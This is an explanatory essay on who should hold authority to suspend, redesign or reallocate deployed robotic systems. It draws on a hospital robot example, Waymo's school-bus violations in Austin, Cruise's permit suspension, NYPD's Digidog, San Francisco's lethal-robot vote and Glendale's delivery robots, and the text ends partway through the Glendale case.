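# Value-based override of automated decisions: who should be able to suspend, redesign or reallocate a deployed robotic system

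## What a value-based override is

A value-based override is a decision to set aside what an automated system does because people judge its goals or effects wrong, whether or not the system is malfunctioning. Such decisions matter most for robots already working among people, where a robot can do exactly what its makers promised and still have effects that somebody finds unacceptable. Engineering alone cannot settle who should have the power to make these decisions.

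In an invented example, a hospital runs a delivery robot that carries medicines, linen and blood samples between wards. The robot meets every target in its contract. It arrives on time, collides with nobody and keeps its motor noise under the agreed limit. But when the ward doors open for it at two in the morning, a chime sounds and wakes patients who need sleep to recover.

If a head nurse decides that clean linen at 2 a.m. is not worth a night's sleep, and keeps the delivery robot off the ward until morning, she has made a value-based override. Nothing is broken, so no repair would resolve her objection. If the robot instead takes a blood sample to the wrong floor and a nurse sends it on to the right one, she has corrected an error in one run and left the goal unchanged. A fault-based stop is a halt triggered because a system has broken down, left its specification or crossed a preset safety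 limit, such as when a wheel sensor fails or the bumper touches a bed. Nobody has to ask what the deliveries are for in order to justify that kind of stop.

A fault-based stop can even overrule the person in charge. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (2009) treats the human driver as the ultimate authority until the vehicle is at grave risk. The automation then takes over, but only to restore a safe state. Engineers can build this because they can specify in advance what counts as unsafe.

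The same approach works, up to a point, for values. If the hospital adds "no chime after ten" to the specification, a robot that chimes at eleven has a fault, and an automatic halt carries out a judgement that people made earlier. Whether a behaviour counts as a fault or a wrong goal therefore depends partly on what people thought to specify. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, call this prior control and contrast it with real-time control, where a person decides as the moral problem arises. Prior control gives people time to deliberate but less knowledge of the circumstances, while real-time control tends to do the reverse. They also concede that no clear boundary separates a machine that carries out a human moral decision from one that makes its own. A guided torpedo plainly carries out a human decision,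 but an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever its software classes as a threat is much harder to place.

"Value-based override" has no settled definition, and "override" alone can mean a car taking control from its driver or a clerk changing a computed result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that notions of human oversight also lack a common foundation. Under their definition, people intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it, which covers both technical failures and unfair or degrading results. The working definition given at the start is narrower because it depends only on the reason for the decision. Override authority, a related term, is the recognised right, with the practical means, to suspend, redesign or reallocate a system.

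### Suspension, redesign and reallocation

Suspension temporarily stops a system or part of its service. The head nurse can do this in seconds with a pause button, or in minutes by removing her ward from the night route. She needs to know only that the robot is waking patients and what won't be delivered while it is stopped, since the 2 a.m. run may carry antibiotics as well as linen. Suspension is the easiest of the measures to undo, but restoration, the decision to let the system resume, need not belong to the person who stopped it. A hospital might let any nurse pause the robot but only a manager restart it.

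Redesign changes a system's goals, rules, software or hardware before or during further use. The manufacturer could silence the chime, fit softer wheels, or change the route planner so that punctuality counts for less at night. Such changes may take anywhere from an afternoon to mute a chime to months to fit new wheels to a whole fleet. Engineers can usually reinstall old software, but by then the pharmacy may have built its rota around the new timetable. Redesign also requires knowledge that nobody on the ward has. Gaube and colleagues note that intervening in an AI system can mean retraining a model or altering the data that feed it. To do this well, they add, people need a map of how the system's makers built it and who supplied the parts.

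Reallocation moves a task from the robot to people or to another system, or back again. Here the hospital gives the night runs to porters. The change can happen the same evening if porters are already on shift, but the hospital must hire if it let them go when it bought the robot. Reallocation is therefore easy to reverse on paper but sometimes very hard to reverse in practice. It requires knowledge of the work, such as how many people work a night shift, what porters notice on their rounds that a robot does not, and which other job suffers when they push trolleys. It need not be an emergency measure. Van Diggelen and colleagues regard a division of tasks that can shift with circumstances as a normal feature of a well-designed team of people and machines.

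These measures require different knowledge, so different people tend to be responsible for them. Gaube and colleagues discuss a radiology case in which software reads head scans for bleeding. A radiologist overrides a single wrong reading. The clinical lead suspends the software for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor, and a governance committee restricts it to certain groups of patients. The committee can see patterns across a thousand scans that the radiologist can't, but it generally knows less than she does about the individual patient.

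### What gets escalated

Most cases reach people like the clinical lead only because a person or a piece of software escalated them. An escalation decision is the choice of what to do with a case that has passed from routine operation to someone with more authority. In the hospital, a nurse reports the disturbed sleep, and the operations manager decides whether to suspend the robot, ask for a quieter one, or leave things as they are.

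*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending a software agent's work and routing the decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, another agent with wider permissions or an external workflow. Work resumes only once an answer arrives. In robotics, AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes an automated taxi that can defer a conflict between values, such as punctuality and saving fuel, to the passenger or to the fleet's management system.

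This depends on what triggers an escalation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists three triggers for software agents: a rule categorically prohibits the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent's reasoning leaves real uncertainty about whether the action is permissible. No rule forbids the delivery robot's 2 a.m. run, and nothing about the run looks uncertain. A lost night's sleep is irreversible in a sense, but it would trigger an escalation only if whoever wrote the trigger thought to count it. Otherwise, the robot would go on waking patients for years without escalating a single case, and a manager who judged it by its escalations would conclude that nothing was wrong.

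Choosing what gets escalated is itself a use of authority, because whoever writes the triggers decides in advance, and out of sight, which harms a decision-maker will hear about. Van Diggelen and colleagues count a decision to delegate to another decision-maker as a moral decision if it affects human values, and the same reasoning applies to a decision not to delegate. A person can also have the same effect as a badly chosen trigger, such as a ward manager who files every noise complaint under "comfort".

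Systems also do not reliably hand over the cases that they should. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism for deferring. Sending every case to a person does not solve the problem, because someone who receives four hundred alerts a night will soon approve them without reading them. Somebody has to choose the threshold for handing over a case, and it matters whether that person works for the manufacturer, the hospital or the public.

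### Who might hold the authority

The candidates run from the machine itself to the people it disturbs. In the hospital they would look like this.

| Possible holder | In the hospital | What it could do about the night runs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | The delivery machine | Halt or reroute under rules that people gave it |
| An AI tool (software that helps people decide about a robot) | A program that compares noise, complaints and delivery times | Alert staff, propose a timetable, or pause the robot if the hospital permits that |
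| The operator | The nurse or dispatcher on shift | Pause the robot at once |
| The deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own operations) | The hospital | Suspend the service, change its hours, bring back porters |
| The provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market) | The manufacturer | Redesign it, or disable it remotely |
| A regulator | A health or product-safety authority | Order a halt or set conditions, within its legal powers |
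| An elected body | A council or parliament | Permit, limit or ban such robots by law |
| Workers | Porters, nurses and their unions | Bargain over which tasks the robot takes |
| People affected | Patients and their families | Complain, campaign or sue; they rarely have a switch |

The robot's place in the table is doubtful because, arguably, a system cannot initiate an override of its own goal. The human candidates may have a formal right to override that they cannot exercise in practice.

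The EDPS describes a well-documented case from Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result but lacked the practical means to use it. They had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A nurse would be in much the same position if pausing the robot left her ward without medicines. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) makes it a design requirement that authorised staff be able to reject a system's output without breaking the workflow around it.

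The motives of the people who can stop a robot also matter, and they matter more when the objection concerns values than when the robot is faulty. Everyone in a hospital wants a broken robot to stop, but some people will not want to stop one that saves money. The EDPS describes field experiments in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed AI recommendations on hiring and lending to about 1,400 professionals. The researchers found no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Hiring and lending differ from robotics, but the result is a reason to doubt any arrangement that leaves value-based overrides solely to the deployer's own staff.

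Outsiders lack the power to override automated decisions. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS wants workers' representatives and affected communities to take part when organisations design and deploy such systems, which would give them an early say but no power to stop a system.

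### Loops, command and meaningful human control

Policy documents usually describe the human role with three phrases, all of which appear in the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, such as a nurse who approves each run. A human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation, such as a dispatcher who helped set the routes and now watches the fleet on a screen. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

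A value-based override belongs mostly to the human in command, because someone who approves runs one at a time is never asked whether there should be night runs. But these phrases are an unreliable basis for a definition. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace "human in the loop" to 1950s control engineering, much of it for aiming weapons, which treated the human as a component whose task should ideally be as simple as an amplifier's. They find that the phrase's meaning has drifted ever since, and that "human in command" is so general that its practicality remains untested. The definition also describes a capability without specifying which human should have it.

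In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to give a better account of human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expresses the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. They start from the point that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may be there merely to press a button when a light goes on. They then draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which says that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

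The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would differ accordingly. For example, an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a delivery robot that is quiet at night only because one ward has carpet does not track the patients' need for sleep, and it will wake them on a hard floor.

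The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the manufacturer's engineer knows that the robot takes no account of sleeping patients but regards the timetable as the hospital's business, while the hospital's manager accepts responsibility for the timetable but believes the robot has a night mode. The condition is not met, because neither of them has both kinds of understanding.

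Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control does not fully settle who may override a system. It requires that the reasons the system tracks be human ones but does not specify whose, and they accept that a system can meet the definition while pursuing bad goals. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon tracks her reasons and the outcome traces back to her, but the attack is still unlawful. The hospital robot could also pass both tests if a logistics manager who fully understands it wants fast deliveries and is willing to answer for the disturbed sleep.

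Meaningful human control therefore identifies someone to answer for the robot but leaves open who may overrule that person. The two philosophers give a partial answer for automated cars, which they think should always follow the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, not an individual driver's interpretation of them. This ranks the public's reasons above the driver's, but it does not settle what should happen when a company believes its cars already follow the rules and a public body disagrees.

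## Waymo and the Austin school buses

A disagreement of this kind arose in Austin, Texas, in the autumn of 2025. Waymo, a self-driving-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service there. It develops the driving software and owns the cars, so it is both provider and deployer. Its cars were passing school buses when Texas law required them to stop. The law applies to traffic in both directions when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, unless the bus is on the far side of a divided highway.

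The Austin Independent School District, which runs public schools in the city and has its own police force, learned from camera footage that Waymo cars were illegally passing its school buses. In 2024 it had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses to catch illegal passing, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. No bus driver had reported a Waymo car, its assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its footage only after a similar pass in Atlanta, Georgia, became public. By 20 November it had counted 19 passes since the school year began in August, or about one and a half a week, according to the local newspaper Community Impact. In one of them, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing the road.

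That day the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The pause was to last until Waymo had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to the district's police, the company "disagreed with our risk assessment". The district asked again on 4 December, after a twentieth pass, and again in January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine passes by then, made a similar request.

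The district was asking for a value-based override, although a fault had prompted the request. Nobody at Waymo wanted its cars to pass school buses, so correcting the behaviour was a repair. But deciding whether the cars should keep running past bus stops until the repair was finished required a judgment about how much risk to children was acceptable, and for whose benefit.

### The recall as a redesign

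The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, had opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of the Atlanta incident. On 24 November Topka (2025), the director of its defects office, emailed Waymo about the Austin letter. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, she asked whether the company had stopped or planned to stop operating at the hours in question, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Her email contained no order. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later, but said it would not suspend service.

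A robotaxi recall can be a form of redesign, consisting of new software and a formal filing that describes the defect. Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing.

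The fault was therefore in how the software prioritized two sensible aims, keeping clear of buses and stopping for them. Nobody disputed that stopping should come first when children were boarding, so Waymo's engineers could correct the priorities without asking anyone outside the company.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, an internal Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. The fix reached all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November.

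Every car had been running the new software for more than three weeks when Waymo filed the recall, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. It put the defect and the remedy on the public record, and NHTSA could later check the remedy. Waymo made each of the decisions itself, including the one to recall, which its Safety Board made on 2 December after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

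### The remote assistant's answer

Waymo cars passed stopped school buses again on 1, 11, 13 and 19 December 2025 and on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's count to 24. The district's police chief said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) that the bus on 1 December had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the Waymo car passed it.

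The January case is the best documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed it from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then drove past the bus.

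The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can give a car information or advice from a distance. A fourth ordinary car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The escalation worked as a designer would hope until the assistant answered. The car stopped and referred the question to a remote assistant before moving, but the assistant's wrong answer allowed it to proceed. Escalating a question of fact only helps if the person is better placed to answer than the machine, and someone in another state who relies on what the car transmits may not be. The reason for the assistant's error is still under investigation, and it could be a poor image, time pressure, inattention or something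 else.

A wrong "no" was also far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sent the car past children who were boarding a bus, while a wrong "yes" would have held an empty car for a minute or so. Even without a better-informed assistant, a designer could account for this difference by requiring a second person to confirm a "no", or by keeping the car still for as long as its own sensors detected a stop arm.

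Like the nurse who approves delivery runs one at a time, the assistant had no say in whether the service should be running at all. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during a period that included 7:55 a.m., but Waymo's management had already refused.

### Whether the fix worked

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the November update, while the district said the update had failed. Both could be right, because the passes seem to have had more than one cause.

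The recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo attributed 12 citations to that behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November the district had counted 19 passes, starting in the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had widely deployed the faulty release. The district's head of transportation told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. The January pass followed a person's mistake. A software change could have fixed the defect Waymo described without fixing these other problems.

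In its letter, the district emphasized five passes that came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. But Waymo was still rolling out the software until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old version. The old version can't explain the five passes from 1 December to 12 January. Five passes in the eight weeks after the rollout, which included some school holidays, is still a lower rate than the earlier one and a half a week. This suggests that the update helped, although the numbers are too small to say by how much.

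Early in December the district and Waymo ran a four-hour joint test, for which the district provided seven buses and a parking lot and Waymo brought two cars. More violations followed. On 14 January a school bus on a special-needs route was involved in another reported incident, which the NTSB is also investigating.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

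Most of the incidents could have occurred after the remedy even if the rate had dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the remedy was complete, and far more time has passed since. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot work out the rate. The agency's statement does establish that violations continued after the fix.

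Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have solved the problem, although that period includes the summer holidays and a citation depends on someone recording the car passing the bus. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding of failure. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, which would put its conclusions in early 2027.

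On the facts, the district was right in November 2025 to doubt that the problem was over, though Waymo was probably also right that its update had reduced it.

### Whether better than human is good enough

Waymo also argued that its cars were already safer around school buses than human drivers. This claim is partly factual, but the two sides would still disagree even if everyone accepted it, because they were using different standards.

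Waymo's case rests on comparing its cars with the human drivers who would replace them. If its taxis stopped running for eight hours a day, many of their passengers would travel in cars driven by people, and people often pass school buses illegally. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the cameras. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and none of the recorded school-bus passes led to a collision. On these figures, a suspension might have put children in more danger overall. Waymo could also object to the condition for restoring service, since no driver, human or automated, can guarantee perfect compliance with the law.

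The company made a similar argument after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If the model is right, the child was better off being hit by the Waymo car than by one with an attentive human driver.

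However, the twelvefold figure concerns pedestrians in general. For school buses, Waymo's safety chief cited "thousands" of encounters a week and said the company was confident that it outperformed people. To test that claim, an outsider would need to know how often Waymo cars and human drivers on the same streets pass a school bus illegally, as a share of their encounters. The district's counts of 7,000 human violations and 24 Waymo violations don't provide those shares, and the counts can't be compared directly because there are far more human drivers.

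The district's case begins with the law, which requires every driver to stop for school buses, even those who break the rule less often than others. Its assistant police chief conceded in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that 24 violations looked like "a small drop in the bucket". But about 98 per cent of those who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets many more buses than a family car does. Still, Waymo's cars share their software, so a correction ought to reach all of them at once. When the cars keep passing buses illegally after the company has announced a correction, people have reason to put less trust in its next assurance.

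The district could also argue that the risk fell on people who gained nothing from the service. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that children were visible in seven of the first 22 recorded passes. The district had also asked Waymo to pause service only at certain hours.

These positions differ on whether a good average excuses a known defect. Suppose a bus driver has a better yearly record than his colleagues but has begun to miss red lights on one particular road. Most parents would still want him kept off that road until somebody had found out what was wrong. "Better than human drivers" seems a reasonable test for whether a city should have robotaxis at all, but a weaker one for whether they should drive past school bus stops at eight in the morning while a fix remains unproven.

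The demand would have greatly inconvenienced passengers, though, because it covered every street in the district, including those with no school buses, during both rush hours, more than eight hours in all. Keeping the cars away from bus routes at those times would have inconvenienced passengers less and might have addressed most of the concern.

Waymo has sometimes restricted service over specific failures rather than relying on averages. In May 2026 it paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were entering flooded streets. That same month, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until it had found and dealt with the causes. The company then recalled 3,871 driving systems and began to resume freeway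 service on 25 June.

One fair explanation for the difference is that in May 2026 Waymo did not yet know why its cars were entering construction zones, whereas in November 2025 it believed it had found and fixed the school-bus problem. That belief was a good reason to refuse the district's first request, but a much weaker one by mid-December. A less charitable explanation is that floods and freeway construction zones endanger Waymo's own passengers, while passing a school bus mostly endangers other people. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

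### Who could have stopped the cars

The district had no power to order the cars off the road, but it could issue citations. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the district's police sent Waymo several $300 tickets. These fines were trivial for a company of Waymo's size. The district also said it was exploring "any and all legal recourse". A court might have granted an injunction, but a lawsuit would have been slow and its outcome uncertain.

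In 2017 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2205, which bars cities and other political subdivisions of the state from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. The usual argument for such a law is that a company cannot run a service under different rules in every town. As a result of the law, the city of Austin and other local public bodies could complain and issue tickets but could not restrict Waymo's service.

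The state could claim more power under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. The law requires companies to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before they carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The department can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. But it had to write its rules first, and companies did not need authorisation until 2026, so there was none to suspend when the district made its demand.

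This left Texas better able to deal with one bad driver than with a fleet. A person who passes a stopped school bus can be fined up to $1,250 for a first offence and can lose their licence for repeating it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses*. The 2017 law treats the owner of an automated driving system as its operator for traffic offences, so Waymo received the tickets, but it had no driving licence to lose.

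Federal powers did not fill the gap. NHTSA can demand a recall if it believes that vehicles pose an unreasonable risk to safety (Carrier Management, 2024), but this power covers vehicle design, and the agency needs an investigation to support a recall. NHTSA does not license taxi services or set their hours, which may be why its director asked Waymo about a pause instead of ordering one. The NTSB has no enforcement authority, although companies typically adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

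In November 2025, therefore, only Waymo could have suspended the service within a day. The school district had a strong reason to want a pause but no authority to impose one, and Waymo would have borne the cost of pausing.

### California's permits

California had shown two years earlier that a regulator can halt a company's driverless operations when driverless cars need a permit. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and it said the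 company had not at first disclosed the dragging.

This suspension proved very hard to reverse. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later and recalled 950 of them in November. Its chief executive resigned that month, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. It later resumed some driving with people behind the wheel but never reopened its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was not the only cause, since the company had also lost the trust of regulators and its owner. But a regulator has reason to hesitate before using such a blunt power on a company whose cars mostly drive well.

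California has since made narrower measures easier. Rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Highway 101. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless operations from freeways throughout the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo's taxis continued to run on ordinary streets.

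This order is close to what the Austin district had wanted, because it removes the cars from the setting where they have gone wrong and leaves the rest of the service alone. Its condition for restoration is also more workable than a guarantee of lawful driving. Waymo must demonstrate effective corrective action, and the DMV, rather than Waymo, will judge the evidence before deciding whether freeway driving can resume, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had judged its own earlier fix sufficient in June, but its cars were back in construction zones by November.

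The order also affected Waymo's service outside California. Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's authority ends at the state line. Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, including Austin, to evaluate its performance. Its taxis left Austin's freeways within days of an incident in California, a year after the company had refused to take them off the city's streets during the school run.

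Even California's power is limited, because the department acted on a danger to public safety. If a robot drives safely but people object to it because it takes up space or serves a purpose they dislike, they need some other authority to act for them.

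## City governments and robots in public places

In several American cities, an elected mayor or council acts on such objections. If the city's own police use the robot, the city is the deployer and can stop using it. If private companies run robots on the city's sidewalks, the city has to act through its power to license them, and other people bear most of the burden of stopping the robots.

### Digidog in New York

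In 2020 the New York Police Department (NYPD) leased a four-legged robot called Spot from Boston Dynamics and nicknamed it Digidog. The robot weighs about 70 pounds, and officers steer it by remote control. Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* (2021) reports that they used it only a handful of times, including at a hostage-taking in the Bronx and a public housing block in Manhattan. Photographs and videos spread, and members of the public, civil liberties groups and the City Council objected. The department ended the roughly $94,000 contract on 22 April 2021, according to Pusic and Garon's *Robot Dogs for Surveillance and Policing* (2024).

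Some people thought Digidog cost too much, others feared for civil liberties, and many found it creepy. None of these objections depended on a malfunction. According to CBS News' *Robotic dog rejoins New York Police Department* (2023), an NYPD official said at the time that the department had ended the contract early because of criticism over militarisation and the policing of low-income communities. This was a value-based override, because the department stopped using a working robot over what it stood for and where officers had taken it. The decision looked permanent at the time but turned out to be a suspension, as a new mayor brought the robot back two years later.

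The police department and, above it, the mayor had the power to stop Digidog. The council could apply pressure, and in 2020 it had passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act by 44 votes to 6. That law requires the police to disclose the surveillance technology they use and the data they collect, but it does not let the council refuse a particular machine.

The police and the manufacturer claimed a real benefit. Boston Dynamics said that Spot could inspect a bomb or help to calm a dangerous situation, and Mayor Eric Adams later said that the police could send Digidog into a building with an armed suspect instead of sending officers. This is plausible, since a city can replace a robot that gets shot, but a few deployments could not show how often the robot would prevent an injury. Pusic and Garon argue that bomb scares and hostage situations are too rare to justify buying such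 robots widely at about $75,000 each. But a robot that saved one officer's life in ten years might still be worth the price. To judge that, the city would have needed an estimate of how many deaths or injuries the robots would prevent, and neither side offered one.

A narrower measure might have answered much of the criticism. The department could have kept Digidog for bombs and barricaded gunmen and barred it from ordinary police work in people's homes, much as California later kept Waymo off freeways but not off city streets. David Gunkel, a professor of communication, told Scientific American that a public housing project was a poor place to use the robot because doing so worsened a large imbalance of power between police and residents. He thought people would have reacted very differently if it had rescued someone from a fire or disposed of a bomb.

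Adams, a former police officer, announced Digidog's return in April 2023. He bought two of the robots, with supporting technology, for about $750,000. "A few loud people were opposed to it and we took a step back," he said of the earlier decision. Restoring the robots required only a mayor who weighed the matter differently. Adams said they were for risky situations such as hostage standoffs, which answered part of the objection about where the police would use them. Critics objected that the city was buying robots while residents could not get food stamps because its agencies were short of staff. The Legal Aid Society also accused the mayor and the police of failing to disclose properly how they would use the robots, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

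The following month, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8–4 to let the police accept a $278,000 Boston Dynamics robot as a donation, with a more useful condition: the police must report every quarter on the robot's use, outcomes and problems. Future councils and mayors can at least use these reports to argue for stopping or keeping the robot.

### San Francisco's vote on lethal force

In November 2022 San Francisco's elected legislature, the Board of Supervisors, voted 8–3 to let the police use remote-controlled robots with potentially lethal force in emergencies. The police had no pre-armed robots, but the policy allowed them to fit robots with explosive charges to use against violent, armed or dangerous suspects when lives were at stake. Officers had to try other means first, and only a few high-ranking officials could authorise an attack. Advocates of civil liberties and police oversight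 objected. Mayor London Breed defended the policy, saying such technology could end violence and save innocent people.

A week later the supervisors withdrew the permission. Pusic and Garon cite a Forbes report of 6 December that attributed the reversal to public outcry and described it as in place "for now".

The San Francisco dispute was about who could decide whether to kill someone with a robot. Unlike in the Digidog case, there was no armed robot in service to suspend, and no one had proposed letting a robot choose whom to kill. The first vote gave the decision to a few senior officers. The second took it away from them, so officers can use lethal force only in person, and left the supervisors to decide whether that should ever change. The police could still use robots to inspect suspicious packages.

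Nothing about the robots can have changed within a week, and the city had no local record of their lethal use to examine. The supervisors learned how strongly their constituents felt. Those feelings would be irrelevant to whether a bomb robot's brakes work, but they matter more to whether the police should be able to kill by remote control, although the supervisors might have found out about them before the first vote. The withdrawal was provisional, so another vote could restore the permission.

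### Glendale's reported moratorium

In January 2025, Serve Robotics, a company that began inside Uber's delivery business, started using robots to deliver restaurant meals along the sidewalks of Glendale, a city in Los Angeles County. The robots complete most trips on their own, and a remote pilot or a worker on the ground helps when they get stuck. Glendale had no rules for the robots, and its law did not prohibit them.

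On 31 March 2026 Glendale's city council voted 3–2 to bring a proposed moratorium back for discussion. It asked its staff to draft two proposals, one with regulations and fees and the other with a pause, according to LAist's *Delivery bots*. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* wrongly reported that the moratorium had passed, and Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026) repeated the error in May. The local paper, Crescenta Valley Weekly, corrected its own headline and explained what the council had voted for. Serve responded as though the city had stopped it and said that it was moving robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. But in May a television crew for Fisher's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots* (2026) followed a Serve robot on a delivery through downtown Glendale.

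The most influential objectors were council members. Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* reports that Ardy Kassakhian complained that the robots had simply shown up on the streets, and that Vartan Gharpetian asked how many there were. Members worried about delivery workers' jobs and about insurance. One had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking a wheelchair ramp. Serve's chief executive said that the company never enters a city without first engaging officials, but the company acknowledged that Glendale's leaders were caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. The council's lack of information was by itself a reasonable ground for a pause, because a council cannot weigh the harm done by a fleet without knowing how large the fleet is or who would pay for an injury.

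Ara Najarian, then mayor, called a moratorium "a knee-jerk reaction". He compared the robots favourably with delivery drivers who double-park and run across traffic, and restaurants had told him they liked the robots. Dan Brotman, another member, welcomed the prospect of fewer cars but wanted to know whether the robots made sidewalks harder for people in wheelchairs to use.

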